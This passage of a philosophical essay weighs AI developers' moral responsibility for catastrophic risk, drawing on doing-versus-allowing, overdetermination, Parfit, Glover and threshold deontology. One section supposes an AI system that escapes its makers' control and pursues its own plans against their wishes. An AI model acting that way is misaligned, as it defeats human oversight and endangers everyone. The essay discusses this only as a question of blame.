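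Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, defend a standard that would support this. They argue that people who make civilian AI systems are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses in conflict, even unintended ones. To show what the standard excludes, they imagine an evil machine that kills a stranger if someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A person who doesn't know about the machine is not to blame for breathing. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame even if they refuse to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks consider the military use of civilian AI closer to the rock case. They point out that Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open language model from EleutherAI, although there is no evidence that anyone designed that model for war.

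They add that a developer can reduce its responsibility by testing what its systems could do in a conflict, putting hidden marks in its models so that others can trace them, and watching for military uses and reporting them. These precautions are much like the decorator's lock. A developer that releases a powerful model has a duty to guard against misuse, because its product creates the danger and it is often the only party that can build safeguards into the model.

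Foreseeability alone does not separate the two choices, since the developer can foresee its rivals' conduct as well as its users'. The difference depends on what the developer supplied and what it had a duty to guard. A developer that pauses usually has no special duty to guard the world against another company's products. The law generally doesn't hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes exceptions for people who have a special status, have undertaken to help, or caused the danger. A company that had persuaded governments to rely on it for protection against dangerous AI would come close to having undertaken the task. If it then dropped the work without warning, it could not use its rivals' free choices as an excuse.

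### Whether an AI system can be an intervening agent

The other 3 points of the developer's risk come from a system that escapes control and acts against its maker's wishes. No human chooses this harm. But if the system forms its own plans and pursues them despite its training, the developer might say that the system made the choice and is the intervening agent.

Philosophers writing about machines and the doctrine of doing and allowing have mostly discussed driverless cars, as Frances Kamm did in 2020 and Fiona Woollard in 2023. A car that swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid five may just be following a rule its designers chose, which would make it much more like a tool than like Pedro. A system that defies its designers is harder to classify. Woollard's view that the answer depends partly on norms we haven't yet settled seems to fit such a system especially well.

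Under current law, such a system could not take over its maker's responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. These people might not know what they are helping with, and so lack criminal intent. The AI agent can't be guilty either, because the law treats it as software or property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. Krook mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court dealt with Chail's crime without deciding whether the chatbot was culpable.

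An AI agent that can't be responsible can't break the chain of causation, any more than a young child could. But its developer isn't necessarily guilty. Krook discusses the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms by learning machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict. It seems unfair to blame the makers for what they couldn't foresee, and there may be nobody else to blame. Krook would close the gap by making developers liable for public harm and systemic risks, in some cases without proof of fault. He thinks holding the AI agents themselves responsible would be impractical.

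The gap doesn't help the developer in the worked example. The developer may be unable to predict how its system would get out of control, but it estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe and launched the system anyway. That makes it more like the person who throws the rock than the one who breathes at the wrong speed.

But a future system that understood what it was doing and could respond to moral reasons might be a responsible agent in its own right. Parents aren't usually to blame for crimes their adult children commit, and a developer might ask why it should be treated differently. One answer is that the system got its motives from training, even if they weren't the ones the developer wanted, so it would not be acting independently of what the developer supplied. Children get their motives from many people besides their parents, and no parent releases a grown child into the world after estimating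 a 5% chance that the child will cause a global catastrophe. The system and its developer could both be responsible, much as Stringer and Omar are, although the developer never wanted anyone to die.

If a system's own agency cleared its maker of responsibility, it would clear rivals too. A reckless company that lost control of its system after the pause would be no more responsible than a careful one that had built first, and the developer that paused could no longer blame its rival. To hold rivals responsible for what their systems do, a developer has to accept responsibility for what its own system does.

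## Dividing responsibility among many developers

Several companies may be able to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and each can then argue that holding back would change nothing. Suppose five developers launch similar systems, all five systems get out of control in the same week, and any one of them would have been enough to destroy civilisation. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because the catastrophe would still have happened if any one developer had held back. Since this is true of each developer, it seems that none of them caused it.

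A developer's choice can make no difference to the outcome for different reasons. In joint causation, as with the five systems, every contributor takes part in the harm. In pre-emption, one developer's system causes the catastrophe while four others are about to launch systems that would have done the same. In replacement, nobody else is doing the harmful thing yet, but someone would step in, for instance by taking the job an engineer turns down or serving the customers a company gives up. As the cases of Sassan and Franz showed, neither pre-emption nor replacement turns doing harm into allowing it. But the cases don't establish how much responsibility each of several developers bears, or what reason any one of them has to hold back.

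### "If I don't, someone else will"

According to the replacement argument, one may do a harmful thing because someone else would do it otherwise. Glover discusses a scientist in much the same position as George (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, the Polish edition of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*). The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could offer the same defence. Few people would accept it from them, but it is hard to refute if we judge acts only by their consequences.

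A scientist may defend taking a job by saying that an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take it. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute this defence. The philosopher David Lyons argued that we have to describe the act fully before we ask. We would then ask what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the same research would go on.

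Glover thought it more promising to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, which the person who takes it might never have done. A refusal on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a pretence for years, and may become less honest in other ways. But Glover conceded that these effects won't always be large enough. An obscure scientist with a family to support and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing.

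In such a case, many people would still refuse, on a principle that Glover took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspected that people who follow this principle are too possessive about their own virtue. He recalled the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners catch hold of it, she kicks them away because the onion is hers. It breaks and she falls back. But Glover's case against the principle also rests on his doubts about the difference between acts and omissions. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing can reply that the scientist would be helping to do the harm, even if others were willing to help instead.

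The argument is also dangerous if many people use it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover, warns that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior". Glover replied in part that a moral view can consistently require people to practise it in secret. That reply doesn't help AI companies that publish policies on marginal risk, because their competitors read them.

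Glover's best-known example concerns harms that many people cause in small amounts. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. Every villager goes hungry again, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, under which each of a hundred acts does a hundredth of the harm if together they make a noticeable difference.

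Glover limited this principle to harms that grow by degrees, so it doesn't support assigning each of the five developers a fifth of the catastrophe. He treated elections differently, because a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that doesn't decide the result contributes nothing to it. Five systems that are each enough to destroy civilisation are more like an election won by a wide margin. The principle fits the competitive pressure in the AI race better, since each company that speeds up may push the others to take slightly less care.

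### Judging what the group does together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, offered a remedy for cases where the harm doesn't grow by degrees. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If we consider only the effects of each act, neither shot made things worse for him, and we reach the absurd conclusion that neither X nor Y acted wrongly. Parfit called it a mistake in moral mathematics to consider only the effects of the particular act. An act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

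Parfit identified the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but he would also have lived if only X and Y had, so Astaire is not in the group. If five developers' systems strike together, the smallest group is all five, so each developer is a member of a group that destroys civilisation.

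Another of Parfit's cases may help excuse a developer that builds only because others do. X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then kills the victim painlessly, as a side effect of saving somebody else's life. Parfit held that Y acts rightly and that only X harms the victim, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. A careful developer could similarly claim that only the reckless companies belong to the group that does harm, provided that it would have stopped if they had. But two developers that each build only because the other does have no such excuse, since if either stopped, the other would too. And a defender of constraints will reject Parfit's claim that it is "morally irrelevant" that Y kills someone.

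Parfit's test for membership works less well in cases of replacement. Franz tortured the prisoner while Hans stayed at home, but the prisoner would have escaped torture only if neither man had been willing to do it. The test therefore seems to make Hans a member of the group that harmed the prisoner, although he did nothing. Parfit asked whom we should count as members. *Participation and Collective Harm* calls the question notoriously tricky and offers its own solution.

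A deeper objection is that a group's guilt may give no single member a reason to stop. If four other developers will launch anyway, the fifth saves nobody by leaving the group. The philosopher Frank Jackson defended the view that Parfit called a mistake, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses the dispute that followed. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that we must first explain how a person's own act can help bring about or prevent the result, and that considerations such as taking part in a group can only build on that explanation.

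*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's remedy and suggests that the agent's intentions make an act wrong in these cases. This explanation fits X and Y, who both wanted to kill, better than it fits reckless companies, because a company that launches a dangerous system for profit doesn't want a catastrophe.

Parfit's account gives a developer something to do besides leaving the group. He held that people who have each done the best they could alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better together. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they should have. On this view, a developer that thinks pausing alone would be useless has a moral reason to propose a joint pause.

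### Two formal tests

The NESS test is a legal test that identifies causes even where no single act made the difference. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from the work of Hart and Honoré, and Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called his account the most successful and influential recent work in the area. On the reading of the computer scientist Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an event is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without it.

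Each of the five developers' launches was sufficient on its own for the catastrophe. A set containing only one launch is therefore sufficient, but removing that launch leaves an empty set, which is not. Each launch is thus a necessary part of a sufficient set, so all five are causes.

Pre-emption is harder for the test. Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Together, the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, so the test seems to count Claire as a cause, although only the bullet killed Pamela. Wright answered that the poison would have been a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that poisoning and drinking the tea guarantee her death in any case, so the test needs a clearer definition of "sufficient". Without one, we still have to trace which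 developer's system did the damage.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a scale of responsibility from 0 to 1. An act has a degree of 0 if it is not a cause of the outcome and 1/(*k* + 1) if it is, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the vote is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. For one of our five developers to be decisive, the other four would have to hold back, so *k* is 4 and the degree is 1/5.

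In Chockler and Halpern's example of pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's depends on which hypothetical changes we allow. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her degree is 1. But this means imagining that an accurate thrower misses for no reason. If we rule that out, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Likewise, with five developers, the one whose system strikes first has a degree of either 1 or 1/5.

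| What happens | Causes | Degree of responsibility | Could one developer have prevented it by holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems strike together, and one would have been enough | All five | 1/5 each | No |
| Five systems strike together, and it took all five | All five | 1 each | Yes |
| One system strikes first, and four others were about to | The first | 1 or 1/5 for the first, 0 for the rest | No |

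### Whether to divide blame at all

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total (in the table's second row they add up to 5), so a degree of 1/5 does not mean a fifth of the blame. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions an alternative, 1/2ᵏ, which would give each of our five developers 1/16 instead of 1/5. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately left out people's intentions and what else those people could have done, both of which seem necessary for judging whether someone acted wrongly.

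If developers divided a fixed amount of blame, each could reduce its share by helping others build the same dangerous system. If one of five developers taught 95 more firms to build it, that developer's degree of responsibility would fall from 1/5 to 1/100. But it would deserve more blame, because its own system would be as deadly as before and it would also have helped to arm the others.

American law on compensation doesn't usually reduce what a wrongdoer owes because others also did wrong. Chockler and Halpern suppose that the bottle was worth $100 and that both rocks hit it at once. If Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. It may be fair for Suzy and Billy to split the cost between themselves, but that doesn't limit what either owes the owner. Similarly, each of the five developers can be fully to blame for launching a system that was enough on its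 own to cause the catastrophe.

### A company, an engineer and an earlier date

A company that claims a 1/5 degree of responsibility is assuming that the other four would have built their systems no matter what it did. Suppose all five use the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that the method has a fatal flaw. If the other four would carry on regardless, one company's pause leaves the risk at 20%. But if there is a 40% chance that they would join the pause, pausing lowers the risk to 12%, so building adds 8 percentage points.

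The company's degree of responsibility changes too. If the others would have joined it in stopping, a catastrophe depends on this company's decision alone, and its degree of responsibility is 1. If they would have carried on, it is 1/5. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/5, or 0.52. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame, because it depends on what the agent believed before acting. They add that a court may care more about what the agent should have believed. Under that standard, a company can't lower its figure by not asking its rivals whether they would stop.

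A single engineer's degree of responsibility is usually smaller than a company's. Suppose the engineer does essential work at one of the five companies, and any of three other applicants would have done it equally well. To make the engineer decisive, we have to remove the three applicants and the four other companies, which is seven changes, so the degree can be as low as 1/8. The replacement argument is also more plausible for an engineer than for a company, because many people can fill most jobs but few companies can build the most advanced systems.

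Even so, the engineer should consider the side effects that Glover described. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, two colleagues publicly confirmed parts of his account of the danger, and hiring a replacement would not undo that. A very small chance of making a difference can also matter. Parfit pointed out that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would save 8,000 lives on average. By this reasoning, an engineer whose safety work is unusually good might do better to stay.

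Suppose that four developers would have caused the catastrophe in 2034, but a fifth enters the race, launches first and causes it in 2032. Nobody else would have caused it in 2032, so the fifth developer's degree of responsibility for a catastrophe in that year is 1, even though it can say that the catastrophe would have happened anyway. Parfit thought that shortening a poisoned man's life by a few minutes mattered little, since it spared him a painful death. Here 8 billion people lose two years each, or 16 billion years of life. They also lose any chance that the catastrophe would have been prevented in those two years. If researchers would have had a 5% chance of preventing it with the extra time, the early launch causes 400 million more deaths on average.

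A new entrant may also set off what Glover called a spiral. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, which leads more people to sell. The AI race could speed up in the same way each time another company joins. Glover observed that nobody can say exactly where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. No company can therefore be sure that its entry was harmless.

### Small shares and large effects

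Parfit used two rescues to show why a person's share of the total lives saved is a poor guide to what their act achieves. In the first, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's share is twenty lives, but the fifth adds nothing and should instead save ten people elsewhere. In the second, all four available people are needed to save the hundred. Each person's share is twenty-five lives, but if one of them leaves to save fifty others, the hundred die.

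The same thing happens with risks. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. If one developer holds back, this falls to about 18.5%. If all five systems happened to fail together, each developer's degree of responsibility would be only 1/5. But before anyone launched, each could have reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points by holding back. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save about 325 million lives in expectation.

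## Deciding how much more a caused catastrophe counts

Suppose a developer does harm if its own system causes a catastrophe, and allows harm if it pauses and a rival's system causes one. Eight billion people may die either way. Whether the developer should care more about avoiding its own catastrophe than a rival's depends on why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and on whether those reasons still hold when everyone's life is at stake. The simplest starting point is to treat both catastrophes as certain.

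### The case for treating them alike

In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) argued that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, a view he had illustrated with Smith, who drowns his cousin in the bath, and Jones, who lets his cousin drown. Killing is wrong, he argued, mainly because the victim ends up dead and so loses a good, his life. Someone we could have saved but let die loses the same good. If the reasons against the two acts are the same, Rachels concluded, neither is worse than the other. He accepted that a particular killing may be worse because of its motive or because the victim wanted to live, but denied that an act is ever worse simply because it is a killing.

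By this argument, a developer has no reason to mind a catastrophe it causes more than one a rival causes, since the loss of life would be the same whoever built the system. But Rachels admitted that he might have overlooked some relevant difference between killing and letting die, and defenders of the doctrine think he did.

Rachels also thought that we underestimate how bad it is to let people die. He imagined a man who watches a starving child die because he can't be bothered to hand over a sandwich he doesn't need. We would call this man a monster, and he would be no less guilty if twenty other people had watched too. Even if the doctrine is true, a developer that paused and then silently watched a reckless rival prepare a dangerous launch would be acting much like this man.

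At the end of his article on withdrawing aid, McMahan raised a doubt about the doctrine's importance. He found it hard to believe that, when someone lets two people die instead of killing one, how that person acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost. *What a way to go*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint on behalf of someone killed by a runaway trolley. The victim wants to come back as a ghost and ask the would-be rescuers why the decision depended on "mere metaphysical taxonomy".

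McMahan's doubt depends on a difference in the number of deaths. If the developer's catastrophe and the rival's would kill equally many people, choosing to allow one rather than cause one leads to no extra deaths. But in the worked example, pausing adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, so the doubt applies.

### Replies to the bathtub cases

The philosopher Scott Hill argues that Rachels's two cases differ in more ways than Rachels intended. Jones could have killed his cousin or let him die, but Smith's cousin was in no danger, so Smith could not have merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway. Hill thinks this is worse than what Smith or Jones did, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. A developer has the same options as the third man, since it could leave the catastrophe to others. But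 unlike the third man, who helps nobody by killing, the developer hopes to make the world safer.

Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. Suppose that killing one of them would bring the child back to life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones. If she is right, people who do harm must be prepared to lose more to undo it than people who allow it. That would matter much more after a limited disaster, when a developer could be liable for enormous repairs, than after human extinction, when nobody would be left to repay.

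Shelly Kagan objected that no single pair of cases can settle the matter. Rachels's inference assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to how good or bad an act is, whatever else is true of the case. Kagan asked why the factors should add up instead of, say, multiplying. If they multiply, a factor could make no difference in one case and a great difference in another, just as doubling changes a million but not zero. Someone could also choose a pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse and draw the opposite conclusion by the same method.

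Kagan's objection is a problem for defenders of the doctrine too, because they rely on cases with only a few victims. Even if it is wrong to drive over one person to get five others to hospital, the difference between doing and allowing may not matter as much when all of humanity is in danger. To know whether it does, we have to look at the reasons behind the doctrine.

Quinn replied to Rachels that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how bad the result is. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) based the doctrine on people's rights.

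### Why doing harm might need more justification

Quinn thought that people have no real say over their own bodies unless they have strong rights against being harmed. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why those rights should take priority over rights to be helped. We could also give people a special say by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but she thought Quinn had not shown why his own division was any better.

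Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then arrive too late for treatment. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder in the first case but need not stop it in the second.

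Woollard explains both judgments by the idea of imposition. If Bob pushes the boulder, his actions intrude on Victor's body. If Bob were morally required to stop it, Victor's needs would intrude on Bob's body and car. Woollard argues that something can belong to a person only if they are protected against both kinds of intrusion. The doctrine of doing and allowing provides this protection, but ranking the upper half of the body above the lower would not.

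Only part of this defence helps a developer that pauses. Bob may refuse to stop the boulder because helping would kill him. A developer that would like to build doesn't pause to avoid a sacrifice. Its best reason for pausing is the protection that other people have against what it might do to them.

In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu (2012) defends the doctrine by counting the bad things involved in killing and in letting die. Someone who lets a person die allows them to lose their life and their authority over it. A killer causes both losses and also unjustly interferes with the victim. To show that such interference is bad in itself, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that doesn't work. The victim loses nothing, but the attempt is still wrong. Liu concludes that killing one innocent person is harder to justify than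 letting one die, but leaves open whether it is harder to justify than letting five die.

Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction between doing and allowing by appealing to what it means to be a responsible agent. People who hold themselves to moral requirements must regulate their own conduct, which is something they do rather than allow to happen. They therefore already give special importance to what they do. Scheffler then argues that moral requirements must reflect this. If morality required us only to produce the best outcomes, we would have to treat our own agency and other people's as mere instruments. But we don't decide whether someone deserves blame by asking whether blaming them would have good results.

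### Five people on each track

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a bystander who sees a runaway trolley heading for five people and can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn it, although this means killing one person instead of letting five die. Parfit used the case to argue that the direction a threat is heading gives us no reason not to redirect it.

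Kamm replied with a version of the case that has five people on each track. It seems clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone, but if killing were no harder to justify than letting die, turning it would also be permissible. Kamm concludes that if the bystander may turn the trolley from five people towards one, they may do so despite the moral difference between killing and letting die.

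Her case shows what the doctrine implies when the harms are equal. If the risk from rivals after a pause were 10%, the two totals in the worked example would be equal, and someone who considered only outcomes would have no reason to prefer either option, but the doctrine implies that the developer should pause. The same holds with a billion people on each track, because adding equal numbers to both gives the bystander no new reason to turn the trolley.

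The developer's position differs from the bystander's in two ways. The people on Kamm's side track are safe unless the bystander acts, whereas the same eight billion people are in danger whatever the developer does. This may weaken their complaint against the developer if it builds. But the bystander redirects an existing threat, while the developer creates a new one, which seems harder to defend.

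Thomson later decided that even the original bystander must not turn the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, so we aren't entitled to turn it onto a stranger. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such an extreme sacrifice from us, but that we still have a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. AI developers would at least share the danger they create, which may show that they are sincere but doesn't give them the right to endanger everyone else.

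### Constraints with and without exceptions

An absolute constraint against killing applies whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* associates this view with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A moderate constraint is overridden when obeying it would have bad enough consequences. Philosophers often call this view threshold deontology.

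Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, contrasts two cases. Leona, a surgeon, could save five dying patients by killing a healthy patient for organs. Janik could stop nuclear bombs from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing an innocent bystander whose body contains the detonator. Someone who accepts an absolute constraint would forbid both killings, while a moderate would forbid only Leona's.

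Johnson argues that the constraint still applies to Janik even though he is permitted to break it. He should act reluctantly and feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, because he has sacrificed an innocent person, even if he was right to do so. We would think badly of him if he felt only the pride of a rich donor whose gift had saved as many lives. By the same standard, a developer that relied on the catastrophe exception to build a dangerous system should not celebrate the launch.

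Moderates can also limit people's freedom to allow harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we plausibly lose this freedom when using it would be disastrous. So a developer that pauses may be obliged to spend much of its money and influence on restraining reckless rivals, even if it would normally be free to leave them alone. But a duty to make large sacrifices itself doesn't imply that it may sacrifice other people.

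The usual objection to moderate constraints is that nobody can say where the threshold lies, or why a thousand lives should justify torturing an innocent person when nine hundred do not. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that moderates add thresholds arbitrarily, to save their theory from counterexamples. Alexander also pointed out that someone one life short of the threshold could reach it by pulling another person into danger. Similarly, a developer whose reasons for building fell just short could strengthen them by provoking its rivals into racing harder. A developer should not be able to use a danger it created on purpose to justify building.

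### When the wrong would itself be a disaster

The exception is easiest to accept when the wrong is tiny compared with the disaster it averts, as when Janik kills one person to save millions. But if a developer causes one global catastrophe to prevent another, the wrong may be as large as the disaster it averts. How moderates measure the threshold then matters a great deal.

One method is to count only the lives saved. Another is to use the balance of good over bad consequences, as Alexander (2000) does when he defines the view in *Deontology at the Threshold*. A third is to use a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a greater benefit to justify it. The table applies each method with an illustrative threshold of 1,000.

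| Choice | At least 1,000 saved | At least 1,000 more saved than killed | At least 1,000 saved for each person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kill 1 to save 1 million | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kill 10 million to save 7 billion | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Kill 2 billion to save 4 billion | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
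| Kill 4 billion to save another 4 billion | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The methods give the same verdicts on small wrongs but not on enormous ones. Counting only the lives saved would permit killing four billion people to save another four billion. That can't be right if the bystander must not turn the trolley from five people towards five others. Counting the net number of lives saved avoids this result, but would still permit killing four billion people to save four billion and one thousand.

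Requiring 1,000 lives saved for each person killed has the opposite problem. With eight billion people alive, nothing could justify killing more than about eight million, because too few people would be left to save. The moderate constraint would in practice become absolute when the stakes were highest.

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, gives the example in the table's third row. We might think that we should kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, which is a thousand saved for each person killed. That ratio would forbid using an atomic bomb that killed 10 million innocent people and saved the human race of 7 billion. Wonnell suggests that no fixed ratio can fit both cases.

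If Wonnell is right, the required ratio should fall as the stakes rise. But his bomb still saves 700 people for each one it kills. In the worked example, building removes only two points of risk for each point it adds, the same ratio as in the table's fourth row. Someone could therefore approve of the bomb but reject building. A developer that relies on the catastrophe exception needs to explain why the ratio should fall as low as two to one. Pointing out that extinction would be terrible isn't enough, because that is true of both catastrophes.

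### The defences when everyone is at stake

Quinn's argument seems to hold at a global scale, since each person's claim to a say doesn't shrink because eight billion others have the same claim. But Quinn was mainly concerned with sacrificing one person to meet the greater needs of others, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit. The remaining complaint would be that the developer had made a decision about people's lives without their agreement. On Quinn's view, a person may waive the right not to be harmed, so it would matter if people had agreed to the danger, but no company could ask everyone on Earth. Approval by elected governments might answer part of the complaint, though not for people who live elsewhere or voted against it.

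Woollard's account requires protection that is strong but not absolute. She says that a person's authority over their body would be little more than lip service if it disappeared whenever something important was at stake. So a developer can't dismiss the constraint just because there is an emergency. But she also accepts that strong enough reasons can override it, and her argument doesn't establish whether preventing twice as much harm would be enough.

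Liu's account gives less support to pausing. It works best when the alternative to killing is a death from disease or a falling rock, which involves no unjust interference. But a rival that recklessly launches a deadly system may interfere with its victims as much as the developer would. If interference is one more bad thing to count, it then counts equally against launching and pausing. To favour pausing, a developer would have to give special importance to its own interference, as a constraint does.

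Scheffler's argument can explain why the developer should give its own conduct that importance. His reasons don't depend on how many people are in danger, so they apply to a global catastrophe as well as to a single death. But they show only that what we do must count for more than what we allow, not how much more, so someone could accept his whole argument and still use the difference between doing and allowing only to break ties.

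So these defences make a good case for pausing when the two catastrophes are equal, and for requiring more than a very small gain in safety before building. They don't show that a developer must pause when rivals would cause twice as much harm. With eight billion lives at stake, the extra 5 points of risk in the worked example amount to 400 million expected deaths, which makes McMahan's doubt hard to dismiss. But the catastrophe exception doesn't by itself permit building. The developer would need a further justification, for example, that building would impose only a small risk, or that each person it endangers would be safer as a result.

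## Applying the constraint to risks

The developer's own system has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so someone who accepts a constraint against causing one has to decide what the constraint forbids when the risk is small.

Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, describes a choice much like the developer's. Australian firefighters burn off vegetation to reduce the danger from larger fires, and many of the country's fiercest bushfires began as such burns when the weather changed. Starting a burn is objectively wrong (wrong given all the facts) if a hot wind is going to blow the flames towards a town. But it may be subjectively permissible (permissible given the firefighters' information) if they had no reason to expect the wind. The developer can't know in advance whether its system will be the one in twenty that goes wrong, so we have to judge its choice by the information it has, which includes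 the 5% risk.

### What to forbid below certainty

The strictest rule would forbid any action that might violate the constraint. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost every action has some chance of doing so. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. The rule would also forbid a company from pausing its research, because its staff would still drive to work.

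At the other extreme, the constraint could apply only to violations that are sure to happen. It would then hardly ever apply, because almost no outcome is certain. A developer could permissibly launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone, as long as the possible benefits were large enough.

A threshold rule falls between these extremes. It forbids an action if the chance of violating the constraint is above a fixed level, such as 2%, and below that level it lets good enough consequences justify the risk. Huemer prefers to drop the threshold and weight the wrong by its probability. If a benefit is just enough to justify an action that is certain to kill someone, a tenth of that benefit is enough to justify one with a 10% chance of doing so. This works only for moderate constraints, because a tenth of an infinitely strong reason is still infinitely strong.

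### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for threshold rules. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes he should kill people who deliberately attack others, but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident. He can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger.

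Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both. The same conflict can arise at any threshold, because two independent risks of *p* combine to 2*p* − *p*², as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

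One could reply that we should judge each shot on its own. Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman who can kill both skiers with a single bullet. The rule would forbid that shot, because it is one action with a 15% chance of killing an innocent person. It is hard to believe that he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Some pairs of actions are acceptable separately but not together. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires, but will set it off by cutting both. Cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other. But shooting one skier doesn't make the other more likely to be innocent, so it is much harder to explain why the marksman should have to stop after one.

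### The risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the problem disappears if constraints protect people one by one. Each skier is then entitled to object only to his own 8% risk of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold, so the marksman may shoot both with any number of bullets. The reply also fits criminal courts. A large court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but it can keep the risk to each defendant low.

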